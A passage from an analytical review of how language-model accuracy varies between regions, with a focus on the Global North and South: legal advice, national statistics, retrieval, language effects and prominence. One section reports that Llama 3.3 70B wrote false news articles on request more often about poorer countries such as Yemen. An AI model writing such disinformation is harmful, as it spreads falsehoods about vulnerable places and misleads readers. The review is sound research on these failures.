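People everywhere have disputes with landlords and employers, but the law varies from place to place. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) therefore compared models' answers to the same legal problems in different cities. They took 100 problems from posts on a Reddit legal advice forum, removed anything that revealed the location, and asked about each one as if it had happened in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each had to cite a legal provision and summarise it. Two qualified lawyers then looked up the provisions and compared them with the summaries.

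The answer contained an error in 45% of cases for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. Some errors were minor, such as a citation that was off by one subsection. The rates for serious errors alone were 24%, 37% and 46%, so minor errors don't explain the difference between the cities. If a model answered that no written law applies, these rates count the answer as free of error. Excluding such answers raises the overall rates to 50%, 61% and 68% and doesn't change the order of the cities.

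All three cities are in rich, English-speaking countries. The results show that accuracy can vary a lot within the North and that the difference between two places can depend on the subject, but they don't directly measure a North–South gap.

| Legal subject | Errors, Los Angeles | Errors, London | Errors, Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 55% | 61% | 79% |
| Crime and traffic | 41% | 55% | 68% |
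| Family | 43% | 55% | 56% |
| Employment | 43% | 48% | 41% |

A test with only housing questions would have found that the models did 24 points worse on Sydney than on Los Angeles, while one with only employment questions would have found that they did slightly better on Sydney. This is probably because Australian employment law is mostly national, while each state has its own tenancy law. The models cited the New South Wales tenancy act 32 times and made an error each time, whereas 39% of answers that cited the national employment act contained errors. Each figure in the table comes from only 25 problems, put to three models, so small differences between figures could be due to chance.

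Havaldar and Santus (2026), in *When RAG Fails to Equalize*, tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 2,135 companies from 15 stock market indices. The multiple-choice questions covered each company's industry, founding year, headquarters and leading figures. Every model did better on large, mostly English-speaking markets than on smaller or less documented ones. Larger models scored higher but showed the same pattern. These results need some caution because GPT-5 scored well below the smaller GPT-5 mini, which Havaldar and Santus could not explain, and because the benchmark compares markets, which don't divide neatly into North and South.

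*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tests 34 models on 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items. Models did best on South America, North America and Europe, and worst on Africa and Asia, a result that fits the North–South division poorly. About 78% of the questions are about North America, which leaves roughly 2,000 for the rest of the world. Annotators also chose subjects they considered popular, such as sport, films and politics, so questions about different continents may not be equally hard.

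*Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that models do worse on geographic facts about Cairo, Kabul and Sucre than about New York. More direct evidence on current models comes from *NaijaFacts*, which covers Nigeria, and INCLUDE-2.0, a multilingual test of regional knowledge.

### Requests for false articles

Models can also be more willing to write false news about some countries than others. Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, asked models to produce news articles based on false claims. They turned 440 real examples into templates, such as a request for an article about a disease outbreak in a certain country, and filled in names from 195 countries. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the article for about 66% of English requests concerning the United States or Britain, compared with 82% for Yemen and 83% for Eswatini.

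Across all countries, the rate tended to be higher in those with a lower Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines life expectancy, schooling and income. The correlation was −0.355, so the index accounts for only about 13% of the variation between countries. A second model classified each request as successful or not, and its labels matched those of human annotators about 90% of the time.

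This differs from an accuracy gap, because a model may write a false article about Yemen and still label the same claim false when asked. Models may be less likely to refuse when they can't recognise a claim as false, but the experiment doesn't separate this from uneven safety training. In practice, the two problems could add up, since false stories about poorer countries may be easier to produce with one model and harder to detect with another.

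### Whether retrieval closes the gap

If models do worse on the Global South because they have retained fewer facts about it, giving them the facts should help. Retrieval does seem to close most of the gap when an equally good document exists for every country and the system finds it. Otherwise, the gap can persist or even grow.

When given the correct article, all three models in Coelho and colleagues' study reached at least 97% accuracy in every region, and the gap almost disappeared. But the article made the task very easy. For the false statements, it was AFP's own fact-check, so the models only had to read the verdict. The three models together still missed 17 of 900 southern judgments and 5 of 900 northern ones. These numbers are very small, but the gap is in the same direction as before.

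WorldBench tested one model, Cohere's Command, both with and without web search. Search reduced its mean error from 0.416 to 0.231, and the difference between the best and worst income groups from 0.15 to 0.02, about what random groups would produce. Differences between regions were more persistent. Moayeri and colleagues found a gap of at least 0.1 between the best and worst regions for all 20 models, including Command. National statistics are also unusually well suited to retrieval, because the World Bank publishes the same indicators for Chad as for Norway, on the same website and in the same format.

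Results for companies are less encouraging. Havaldar and Santus gave each model the opening paragraph of each company's Wikipedia page. Every model became more accurate, but accuracy still tended to be higher for the markets where it had been high without the paragraph. They conclude that models make better use of evidence about things they already know.

This may be true, but a simpler explanation is that Wikipedia's opening paragraphs about Ghanaian companies may contain fewer of the answers, if they are shorter than those about American ones. The correct answers came from the fact boxes on the Wikipedia pages, and an opening paragraph doesn't always mention the founding year or the chief executive. Limiting the comparison to questions whose answer appears in the paragraph would test this.

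Models also often adopted false information when Havaldar and Santus replaced the paragraph with one about a different company, edited to carry the right name. Larger models were somewhat less likely to do this, and strong prior knowledge sometimes helped. A system that retrieves the wrong page for a question about a little-known company may therefore do worse than one that retrieves nothing.

When models had to find the evidence themselves with a Wikipedia tool, the gap widened for two of Coelho and colleagues' three models. Claude's gap doubled from 14 points to 29, while Llama's went from 14 to 16, a change of only eight statements. GPT-4o's gap stayed at 19 points because its accuracy fell by similar amounts in both regions, from 75% to 42% in the North and from 55% to 23% in the South.

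Much of this decline came from "unclear" labels, which rose from 184 to 396 for GPT-4o and from 49 to 285 for Claude. Apparently these models used the label when they could not find confirmation. Wikipedia is a poor source for checking rumours about recent news, and it probably covers fewer local events in Africa than in North America. A tool that searched news sites might have done much better, so the result is stronger evidence against relying on a general encyclopedia than against retrieval in general.

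Khan and colleagues did use a web search. It retrieved five documents for each claim, and a model then decided whether they supported the claim. Accuracy was highest for the United States, and for several other regions it was best when the search was in the region's own language. The check sharply reduced the number of false articles, but it also blocked many articles based on true claims because the search found nothing to confirm them. The Wikipedia tool has a similar problem. A system that treats missing evidence as a reason for doubt will wrongly reject true claims most often when they come from poorly documented places.

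The documents a search returns also depend on the country. In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about 1,901 news events from April and May 2025 in nine Latin American countries. They sent the questions to three search engines and four language models with web search, varying the question's language and the user's location. For people searching from their own country in its main language, only 41.3% of the news outlets returned by the search engines were domestic. The share was lower for the language models, by 3.6 points for GPT-4o mini and 11.6 points for Perplexity's Sonar.

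The domestic share was generally higher in countries with more registered web domains. It averaged above 50% for both the search engines and the language models only in Brazil and Argentina. Kerche and colleagues measured where the sources came from and did not check the answers, so their results don't show that the models were wrong more often. A foreign news agency can report a Peruvian election well but is less likely to cover a change in Peruvian tenancy law or the closure of a rural clinic, so a search that favours foreign outlets may return nothing useful on those topics.

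## Region, language and prominence as explanations

A model may get a question about Chad wrong for at least three reasons. It may lack facts about Chad in particular. It may be able to answer correctly in another language but not in the language of the question. Or the fact may be obscure, in which case the model would do just as badly on an equally obscure fact about Norway. Each explanation, taken alone, predicts different test results.

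| Explanation | Chad, in English | Chad, in Arabic | Norway, in Arabic | Equally obscure fact about Norway, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks facts about Chad | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| The model is weak in Arabic | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| The fact is obscure | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

To separate the effects of region, language and prominence, a researcher would have to ask about both countries in both languages and include northern facts that are as rarely written about as the southern ones. None of the studies below does all of this. Together they provide quite a lot of evidence about language, but less about whether a gap remains after accounting for obscurity.

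### Nigeria, Britain and the United States in five languages

*NaijaFacts* makes the first comparison. Native speakers and statistics experts at Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria wrote 100 questions, mostly about population and health statistics, in Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, and translated them into English. The team then used official statistics to answer the same questions for Britain and the United States, substituting a close equivalent where a question made no sense for another country. Asking each of the 100 questions about three countries in five languages gives 1,500 questions per model. The table shows average accuracy for eight models: six large ones from the United States, Europe and China, and two small ones adapted to African languages.

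| Language of the question | Nigeria | UK | US | UK minus Nigeria | UK divided by Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20.1% | 49.2% | 50.2% | +29 points | 2.4 |
| Pidgin | 17.5% | 44.9% | 44.2% | +27 points | 2.6 |
| Hausa | 15.1% | 35.2% | 35.1% | +20 points | 2.3 |
| Igbo | 13.2% | 34.2% | 33.5% | +21 points | 2.6 |
| Yorùbá | 11.2% | 27.5% | 26.6% | +16 points | 2.5 |

The team attributes most of the gap to missing knowledge, because models do about 30 points worse on Nigeria even in English. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowers accuracy on Nigeria by another 9 points. The evidence is clearer in the strongest models than in the averages. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 answered 66–79% of the British and American questions correctly in English, but only 28–29% of the Nigerian ones. When the questions were in Nigerian languages, GPT-5.6's and Claude's scores on Britain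 and America changed by only −6 to +3 points, so these two models can evidently read the questions but don't produce the Nigerian figures.

Asking in Yorùbá lowers accuracy by 22–24 points on questions about Britain and the United States and by 9 points on questions about Nigeria. The team concludes that language does the most damage where a model has more knowledge to lose. But the relative loss is nearly the same for each country, with Yorùbá removing 44% of the right answers on Nigeria, 44% on Britain and 47% on the United States. Accuracy on Britain is also about two and a half times that on Nigeria in every language. Language and country therefore seem to be separate handicaps that multiply. The gap between countries is narrower in Yorùbá, but Yorùbá speakers still get fewer right answers about all three.

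The team also asked questions in each Nigerian language but requested the answers in English, and average accuracy changed by less than two points. The models still had to understand the Yorùbá questions, so the team goes too far in concluding that a model that fails on a Nigerian fact in Yorùbá lacks the fact. On one question, about the age range of women interviewed in a national survey, all eight models were right in English but only four were right in Yorùbá, even though the other four had the fact.

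A model's failure to answer in English doesn't prove that it never stored the fact, either. Calderon and colleagues showed that models often store facts they cannot recall, at least when the facts are fairly prominent. But a model may well never have stored a figure printed once in a survey table. The "knowledge effect" in *NaijaFacts* is best understood as a failure to produce the fact in English, whatever the cause.

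There are some doubts about how well the three sets of questions match:

- **One report supplies most of the Nigerian answers.** It is the 2024 Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey, published in 2025, and it accounts for 81 of the 100. One of the small models, AfroLlama, came out in 2024 and can't have seen it. The team replies that models did no better on the 2006 census (9.2%) than on the 2024 survey (8.6%), but the census figure rests on three questions.
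- **Some northern answers are easy to guess.** Eight British and nine American answers come from an international database on water and sanitation, where rich countries score close to 100%. Even if models got all of these right and all the Nigerian equivalents wrong, this would explain at most 8 or 9 points of the gap.
- **Eleven of the Nigerian questions aren't about statistics at all.** They ask, for instance, what the abbreviation TFR stands for (total fertility rate). Models got 59.8% of these right, so the figure of 20% in English flatters their knowledge of actual Nigerian statistics.

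None of this seems enough to remove a gap of 30 points, let alone the gap of 37 points or more for the strongest models.

### Fifty-four African countries

To see whether Nigeria is unusual, the team built a set of 118 to 125 English questions for each African country and tested Claude Opus 5 on them. Accuracy ranged from 28.8% for Chad to 58.4% for Morocco.

These figures combine subjects of very different difficulty. Claude correctly answered 95.8% of the questions on culture and 97.7% of those on politics, but only 26.0% of those on statistics. Each country has about 25 of the easy questions. The last column shows roughly what Claude's accuracy on statistics alone would be if it got 24 of them right for every country.

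| Country | Questions | Accuracy | Statistics only (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | 125 | 58.4% | 49% |
| South Africa | 124 | 46.8% | 34% |
| Nigeria | 125 | 36.0% | 21% |
| South Sudan | 125 | 34.4% | 19% |
| Chad | 118 | 28.8% | 11% |

With about 125 questions per country, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of around 9 points, so the 12-point difference between South Africa and South Sudan could just about be due to chance. Accuracy doesn't follow wealth across the full list of countries, although it may seem to in these five. It was much higher for Guinea (52.8%) and Burundi (45.6%) than for Botswana (33.6%) and the Seychelles (29.4%), which are far richer.

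This part of the study has no northern countries, so it can't measure a North-South accuracy gap. It does show that accuracy depends heavily on subject area. A test on African capitals and presidents would show that Claude knows the continent very well, and would leave room for a gap of at most a few points. Subject area may also determine how much language matters. *NaijaFacts* notes that Afri-MCQA, an earlier test of everyday African culture, found language to be the main limitation. Models already know most of the culture, so the remaining errors come from language.

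Language models also struggle with numerical questions about rich countries. *LocalBench* (2025) has 14,782 questions about 526 counties in the United States, many of which depend on county newsletters, local forums or neighbourhood-level census figures. Models reached 56.8% on its narrative questions but less than 15.5% on its numerical ones. Part of what looks like ignorance of Africa is therefore a general weakness with obscure numbers. That weakness can't explain the whole gap, because the British and American questions in the main study were also mostly numerical.

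### Facts that only local sources record

If obscurity explains the gap, models should be less accurate on poorly documented facts from every region. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 220,000 multiple-choice exam questions from 86 countries, which GPT-5.5 sorted by the kind of knowledge they require. The table gives average accuracy for four commercial models (Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7). Every question has four options, so guessing would score 25%.

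| Kind of question | Original language | English translation |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer everywhere, such as mathematics | 77.2% | 75.2% |
| Depends on local rules, such as speed limits | 73.7% | 68.4% |
| Widely documented regional fact, such as a major war | 83.8% | 81.7% |
| Locally documented regional fact, such as a folk custom | 69.3% | 60.8% |

Accuracy is 14.5 points lower on locally documented facts than on widely documented ones. For downloadable models, the gap is 14.4 points. If weak language skills caused the gap, translating the questions into English should shrink it, but for the commercial models it grows to about 21 points.

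Part of this growth may come from the translations, which GPT-5.5 produced and nobody fully checked. The name of a dish or a dance can easily lose its meaning in English. The sorting is also a little circular, because GPT-5.5 labels the facts and is one of the models tested. It labels a fact as locally documented if it judges that English-language sources rarely cover it. Its labels matched those of human annotators about 80% of the time, but Romanou and colleagues had no independent measure of how often each fact appears in text.

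Some regional facts seem to be missing from models in general. For 13.6% of questions about regional facts, 23 models together scored at or below chance in both the original language and English. The share was far higher in some countries.

| Country | Questions | At or below chance | Of these, significantly below chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | 259 | 37.5% | 32.8 points |
| Israel | 117 | 36.8% | 17.9 points |
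| Ghana | 5,708 | 34.2% | 16.6 points |
| Hungary | 94 | 30.9% | 17.0 points |
| Nigeria | 8,406 | 30.0% | 15.9 points |
| Finland | 92 | 16.3% | 7.6 points |
| Kenya | 2,189 | 15.2% | 8.7 points |

The list doesn't divide neatly into North and South. Models do as badly on questions from Qatar, Israel and Hungary as on those from Ghana and Nigeria, and about as well on Finland's questions as on Kenya's. This doesn't rule out a gap, because each country's questions come from different exams, on different subjects and at different levels, and Romanou and colleagues warn against comparing countries. The samples for Hungary, Israel and Finland are also small.

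Most of Qatar's bad questions score well below chance (last column), which suggests another reason for caution. Scoring that low requires many models to choose the same wrong option, which points to a shared misconception or a mistake in the answer key.

The main worry for Ghana and Nigeria is that GPT-5.5 may not translate their questions well, because these come in 19 language entries, including Ga, Dangme and Ekpeye. If it garbled a question, the models would fail in both versions, and a language problem would look like missing knowledge.

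### Whether the local language gives better access

Testing a model in English rather than the original language can raise or lower its score on questions that depend on a region. In the study by Romanou and colleagues, all four commercial models scored 4 to 10 points higher on such questions in the original language, while 18 of 20 downloadable set-ups did better in English.

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, propose that two effects pull against each other. A model may understand English better than Telugu, but find facts about Telugu culture more easily when someone asks in Telugu. To separate the two, they compare languages on cultural questions and on general ones, such as science:

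knowledge advantage = (local − English on cultural questions) − (local − English on general questions)

The second bracket measures how well the language model handles the language, and subtracting it leaves the part specific to cultural knowledge. Because the two sets of questions differ in difficulty, the analysis first fits a statistical model in which the chance of a right answer depends on the language model's ability minus the question's difficulty. Abilities are measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a right answer.

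For Telugu and Nepali, the average difference was −1.22 on general questions and −0.27 on cultural ones, giving a knowledge advantage of +0.95. With these differences, a model that scores 70% in English on both sets would score about 41% on general questions and 64% on cultural ones. The model still does better in English on cultural questions, but by much less than its weakness in the other language would suggest.

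Across 13 languages and roughly 80 models, performance on general questions was almost always worse in the local language. But the knowledge advantage was positive in 98% of the reported model-language combinations, and it was larger for models built in the region, such as Chinese models answering in Chinese.

The questions' original languages may explain part of this result. The general questions come from a benchmark written in English, and the cultural ones from local exams. If each set works best in its original language, the test would show a positive "knowledge advantage" even if cultural knowledge were equally accessible in both languages. Native speakers checked the English translations of the cultural questions, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. None of the 13 languages comes from Sub-Saharan Africa, so the result may not carry over to the countries where accuracy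 seems lowest.

One can apply the same subtraction to *NaijaFacts*, where the Nigerian and British questions were originally in the same languages. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowers the log-odds by 0.69 for Nigeria and 0.94 for Britain, a knowledge advantage of about 0.25 for Yorùbá. That advantage is smaller than in Zhang and colleagues' study, and it disappears if one compares ratios of accuracy. Someone who wants a Nigerian statistic is still better off asking in English.

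### How much prominence explains

The best-known places tend to be the best documented, so models may answer questions about them more accurately. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested this with 557 questions about places, institutions and other entities in Wikidata, a public database of facts. The share of models that answered a question correctly had a correlation of about 0.50 with the number of Wikipedia language editions linking to the entity, on a logarithmic scale, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation between questions.

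For 78 of the questions, Li also had the number of views of the English Wikipedia page. Page views correlated with accuracy at 0.77, and once the analysis included them, the number of language editions added nothing. Coverage in English seems to matter more than coverage in many languages, though 78 questions is a small sample. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) reports a compatible result from prompting 27 models in English about topics tied to particular countries. For five of eight countries, the models' claims reflected English Wikipedia significantly more than the local-language one, and the reverse was true for none. The study measured the variety of the claims, not their accuracy.

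A famous place can still have obscure facts. Li compared questions about names with questions about founding years.

| Wikipedia editions linking to the entity | Correct on names | Correct on years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 29.9% | 25.9% | 4 points |
| 6–15 | 61.4% | 53.3% | 8 points |
| 16 or more | 72.8% | 47.3% | 26 points |

A well-known bridge appears in thousands of documents, but few of them give the year it opened. Founding years of towns were the hardest, with accuracy 31 points lower than the number of editions would predict, while accuracy on founding years of academic journals was 20 points higher than predicted. Accuracy therefore depends on how often text states the particular fact, and the fame of the country or town is only a rough guide to that.

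This undermines one of the conclusions in *NaijaFacts*. The paper argues that prominence can't be responsible for the Nigerian gap, because the United States is far more prominent online than Britain, yet models' scores on the two countries are within one point of each other. But both countries are extremely well documented, and extra coverage may stop helping beyond a certain point, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of the much larger drop in coverage from either country to Nigeria. *NaijaFacts* instead attributes the gap to Nigerian figures appearing in tables inside PDF reports, while training text is mostly prose. That explanation also relies on prominence, but of facts rather than countries.

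Direct evidence also shows that obscurity lowers accuracy in the North. *Information Asymmetry across Language Varieties* (2026) tested models on facts that appear in the Bavarian or Cantonese Wikipedia but not in the corresponding German or Mandarin article. Models answering from memory consistently failed, including on the Bavarian facts, although Bavaria is one of the richest parts of Germany.

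### "Once prominence is controlled for, there is no geographic bias"

One could therefore argue that models have no geographic bias, only a bias against obscure facts, and that southern countries happen to have more of these. Two measures help assess this argument. The total gap is the difference in accuracy between northern and southern questions. The adjusted gap is the same difference between questions of equal prominence. The argument is fully correct in the following invented example.

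| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on well-documented facts | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy on obscure facts | 30% | 30% |
| Share of questions about well-documented facts | 80% | 30% |
| Overall accuracy | 70% | 45% |

The gap adjusted for prominence is zero, because the model is equally accurate on equally prominent facts about the North and the South. Users still get 55 wrong answers per 100 questions about the South and 30 per 100 about the North, a total gap of 25 points.

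*Mapping the City Through the Lens of Language Models* (2026) reports such an adjustment, though for how models rank cities from anonymous profiles, not for accuracy. The models never saw where the cities were, so they could not have favoured a region by name, but they still ranked North American cities 10.3 points above the global baseline. Adjusting for population, built-up area and density reduced this gap to 1.5 points, and also adjusting for local human development brought it to −2.3. For European cities, the same adjustments reduced the gap from 14.1 points to 10.2 and then to 4.2.

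It is still unknown whether the adjusted gap in factual accuracy is zero, because none of the studies above compared northern and southern facts that appear equally often in training text. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran drew all their questions from Wikipedia, so every fact had at least some documentation, and models still did worst on Africa and Asia. But this is a weak control, because some Wikipedia pages are far more prominent than others.

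The number of Wikipedia editions seems to be a poor measure of prominence, but a better one would be hard to construct. If the measure is poor, some of the effect of prominence will remain in the adjusted gap and look like an effect of region. Prominence is also related to wealth. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) reports that models' errors in predicting national opinion were smaller in countries with more internet use and higher income, with correlations of −0.49 and −0.52 for Gemini. Regression can adjust for several such variables at once, but it can't easily separate the effects of two that rise and fall together. The effect of prominence may vary by subject too. *Remembering Unequally* (2025) reports that in engineering, models recall the co-authors of highly cited researchers much better than those of little-cited ones,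 but in clinical medicine only slightly better.

Whether to adjust for prominence also depends on where the difference in prominence comes from. If a researcher asks for the same mortality rate in Norway and Chad, and Chad's appears in fewer documents, that difference exists outside the test. It is part of how being in the South leads to wrong answers, so adjusting for it removes some of the gap that a user would want to know about. But if a researcher happens to pick famous rumours from America and obscure ones from Africa, the choice of questions creates the difference. Adjustment is then appropriate even for someone who only cares about what users experience, because users might never ask about those rumours.

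Which gap to use depends on the purpose. A ministry deciding whether to rely on a model for African statistics needs the total gap on the questions its staff will ask. A developer trying to fix the problem also needs the adjusted gap, which compares equally well-documented facts. If the adjusted gap is close to zero, more documents or better retrieval should help. If it is large, something else is wrong, perhaps in later training or in how the model handles unfamiliar names. Familiarity doesn't always give the North an advantage. In *Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025), a test involving time zones, Llama 3 70B did best on questions that included African countries.

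## Studies in which the gap vanishes or reverses

Some studies find no northern advantage, and a few find that models do better on questions about the Global South. The clearest reversal is in Hung's June 2026 test on national statistics about AI, in which all four models were more accurate on the South, by 5 to 15 percentage points. Four months earlier, Hung's pilot study on the same subject had found a northern advantage. Tests with time zones, French quiz questions and factual lists also show regional patterns that don't fit a simple North–South division.

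### The February pilot

*Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026) tested Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta released in April 2024, on 1,704 questions. The questions covered eight statistics, including private investment in AI, AI patents granted and government readiness for AI, for 213 countries and territories. They all used the same template and asked for the 2025 value.

| Kind of reply | Share of replies |
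|---|---|
| Stated that it had no data | 44.0% |
| General remarks without a figure | 43.8% |
| A number or specific fact | 11.4% |
| Objected to the question | 0.7% |

(In one objection, the model pointed out that Afghanistan is a country, not a computer, and so has no processing speed.)

Hung labelled replies that contained a number "factual" and called their share for each country its "knowledge rate", but did not check any of the numbers, as the paper acknowledges. A model released in April 2024 can't have been trained on figures for 2025, so any number it gave was at best an extrapolation. Replying that it had no data was the right response to nearly every question. If the model refused more often for poor countries, its responses for those countries were better.

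The paper concludes that the model's knowledge is concentrated in richer regions, but it gives no overall rate for the North or the South. It relies mainly on two ranked lists. The first contains the 30 countries and territories with the most refusals. Ten are in Sub-Saharan Africa, and none are in Western Europe or East Asia. But Sub-Saharan Africa has 48 countries, so a random list of 30 would include about seven from the region.

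The second list contains the 20 countries and territories for which the model most often gave a number, and it shows little sign of a northern advantage. Only five are in Europe or Australia, and one, Angola, is also on the first list. The list includes Laos, Madagascar and Anguilla but not the United States, Britain, Germany, China or Japan.

These rankings are mostly noise. The model gave only about 194 numbers for 213 countries. With eight questions per country, one extra number raises a country's knowledge rate by 12.5 percentage points. Hung did the work in a two-day hackathon, and the June paper calls it methodologically flawed. The pilot is therefore very weak evidence of a northern advantage, so the June result overturns little evidence.

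### The June study

Hung's second study kept the same subject but changed nearly everything else. The reference values came from the Global AI Dataset, which Hung had compiled from 11 international sources. Hung chose 18 statistics with values for at least ten countries, dropped any that closely duplicated another, and used six years between 2010 and 2023. All six years fall before the models' training data ends, which fixes one of the pilot's main problems.

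This gave about 2,990 combinations of country, statistic and year. Hung asked about each one in three ways: directly, by comparison with the regional average, and in a short scenario about policy analysis. Four models answered every version, and Hung scored the 35,880 responses with a tolerance of plus or minus 10%.

| Model | North | South | Gap in points | South divided by North |
|---|---|---|---|---|
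| Mistral Large 3 | 29.7% | 44.5% | −14.8 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25.1% | 37.2% | −12.1 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.6% | 30.6% | −11.0 | 1.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 15.9% | −4.9 | 1.4 |

The average gap is about −11 points. All four models were about one and a half times as accurate on Global South questions as on Global North questions. Llama's gap is much smaller than the others in points, mainly because its accuracy was low on both groups.

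Abstentions can't have produced this reversal, because the models almost always gave a number. The pilot's method would have counted nearly all of these responses as "factual", even though most were wrong, so any measured gap would have been very small.

Hung also compared five world regions with a logistic regression that adjusts for model, year and subject area and gives each country its own baseline. The table shows each region's odds of fabrication relative to Europe's, so a ratio below 1 means fabrication is less likely than for Europe.

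| Region | Accuracy | Odds ratio for fabrication | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 35.1% | 0.52 | 0.38 to 0.71 |
| Americas | 30.2% | 0.66 | 0.48 to 0.91 |
| Asia | 28.1% | 0.79 | 0.62 to 1.01 |
| Europe | 24.4% | 1 | Baseline |
| Oceania | 23.5% | 0.94 | Not given |

For example, if a model fabricates 75 of 100 answers about Europe, an odds ratio of 0.52 means it fabricates about 61 of 100 answers about Africa.

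The interval for Africa is well below 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Adjusting for subject area also makes it less likely that southern questions fell into easier areas, although questions within one area can still differ in difficulty between regions. Hung attributes the reversal mainly to the 10% band, which treats small and large numbers differently, and to which countries have recorded values, and doesn't conclude that the models contain more knowledge about the South.

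The study also tested whether the developer's home country matters. Fabrication rates were lower on Global South questions than on Global North questions by 10.0 points for the two Western models (Llama and Mistral) and 12.0 points for the two Chinese ones (DeepSeek and Qwen). Hung calls the evidence for a difference marginal (p = 0.076), but even that seems too strong. The gaps for the two Western models, −15 and −5 points, differ by 10 points, while the Western and Chinese averages differ by only 2. With only two models in each group, the study can't separate the effect of the developer's country from differences between individual models.

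The scoring is also open to some doubt. Hung asked the models 5% of the questions a second time, with settings meant to make the replies repeatable. The two replies fell into the same category 90% of the time overall, but only 84% for DeepSeek. This measures how stable the replies are, not whether the automatic classifier sorted them correctly. The paper mentions a manual review of another 5% sample but gives no result. Still, the classifier would have to make very different errors on northern and southern answers to create a gap of −11 points, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

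All four models date from 2025. Hung left out DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, because its replies didn't suit the test's format. Reasoning especially helps models recall rare facts, so the results may not apply to models that reason this way.

### Accuracy by theme

The 18 statistics belong to eight subject areas, which Hung calls themes and takes from a conference on responsible AI. The theme names only loosely describe the statistics. "Transparency" consists of counts of publications and patents and a measure of how often a country's papers are cited, while "Safety" covers the size of a country's AI models and the computing power used to train them. Poor accuracy on Safety therefore doesn't mean that the models are inaccurate about AI safety itself.

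| Theme | Statistics | Countries with values | Odds of fabrication relative to Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | National AI strategy (yes or no), AI laws passed | 35 and 124 | 0.34 |
| Adoption | Digital government, business skills, technology skills, firms analysing big data | 198, 119, 69 and 34 | 0.45 |
| Fairness | Women's share of computer science degrees and doctorates | 21 and 16 | 0.75 |
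| Transparency | AI publications, AI patents, citation impact | 171, 115 and 171 | 1 |
| Security | Security breaches in all firms and in technology firms | 36 and 36 | 1.59 |
| Safety | Computing power used in training, model size | 22 and 25 | 11.93 |
| Accountability | Mentions of AI in parliament | 80 | Not given |
| Ethics | Survey answers on AI's benefits and on nervousness about it | 34 and 35 | Not given |

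Average accuracy ranged from 1.8% on Safety to 42.2% on Regulation. Each model gave 342 answers on Safety. Llama got none right and Qwen got one, so the other two models gave nearly all of the roughly 25 correct answers. On Regulation, Mistral and Qwen were right slightly more than half the time, which implies an average of about 31% for DeepSeek and Llama. A yes-or-no question about national AI strategies probably raised accuracy on Regulation, since a guess is much more likely to be right on such a question than on a count of patents.

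The differences for Safety, Regulation and Adoption are clearer than those for Fairness and Security, which could be due to chance (p = 0.074 and p = 0.395). All four models did worst on Safety, and Regulation was among the best themes for each.

Accuracy also varied somewhat by year, and was 30.7% for 2010, 24.2% for 2022 and 27.6% for 2023. The models therefore didn't get steadily worse as the years asked about approached the end of their training data. This comparison is rough, because most of the statistics have no values for 2010 and some exist for just one or two years.

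### The gap within each theme remains untested

These figures show that some themes are harder than others, but not whether the accuracy gap between North and South varies by theme, which was one of Hung's research questions. The same overall gap could come from a moderate southern lead in every theme, or from a large southern lead in Adoption partly offset by a northern lead in Transparency.

Hung doesn't report North and South accuracy within any single theme. The paper's regression has separate terms for region and theme, so it assumes that the odds ratio of 0.52 between Africa and Europe is the same in all eight themes. Testing that assumption would require an interaction term, which lets the difference between regions vary by theme. The paper found that the four models agree on which themes are hardest, but this doesn't establish its conclusion that the "thematic structure of geographic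 bias is largely model-invariant".

Hung's other evidence on this question is a principal component analysis, a method that looks for a few combined scores, or components, that can stand in for many separate ones. Hung applied it to a table of each country's accuracy on each of 18 statistics. The first component captured 11.3% of the variation, and 15 components were needed to reach 90%. If models were simply accurate about some countries and inaccurate about others, accuracy on all 18 statistics would tend to rise and fall together, and the first component would capture much of the variation. Hung concludes that geographic bias is spread over many dimensions.

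This result is hard to interpret because a table of random numbers would look quite similar. With 177 countries and 18 unrelated statistics, the first component should capture about 9% of the variation, and reaching 90% should take 15 or 16 components. Also, judging by the number of countries with values for each statistic, at most about 41% of the cells in Hung's table could contain a result. The paper doesn't explain how Hung handled the empty cells, and common remedies, such as filling them with the average, would hide any shared pattern.

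Even with a complete table, this analysis would show only whether a country's accuracy on one statistic correlates with its accuracy on another. It wouldn't measure the gap between North and South within a theme. The scored responses could be used to measure that gap, at least in themes such as Transparency and Adoption. Security has almost no data from the South to compare, since nearly all its data come from rich and mostly European countries.

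### Time zones

*Around the World in 24 Hours* tests whether models can work out the time in another city. For example, if it is 5:24 pm on 14 September 2023 in Zagreb, what time is it in Managua? The answer is 9:24 am, but Llama 3 70B answered 11:24 am. In a harder version, the model must work out what time it will be in the second city after a given number of hours. The test pairs 289 cities in 217 countries, and the researchers gave it to eight open models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families.

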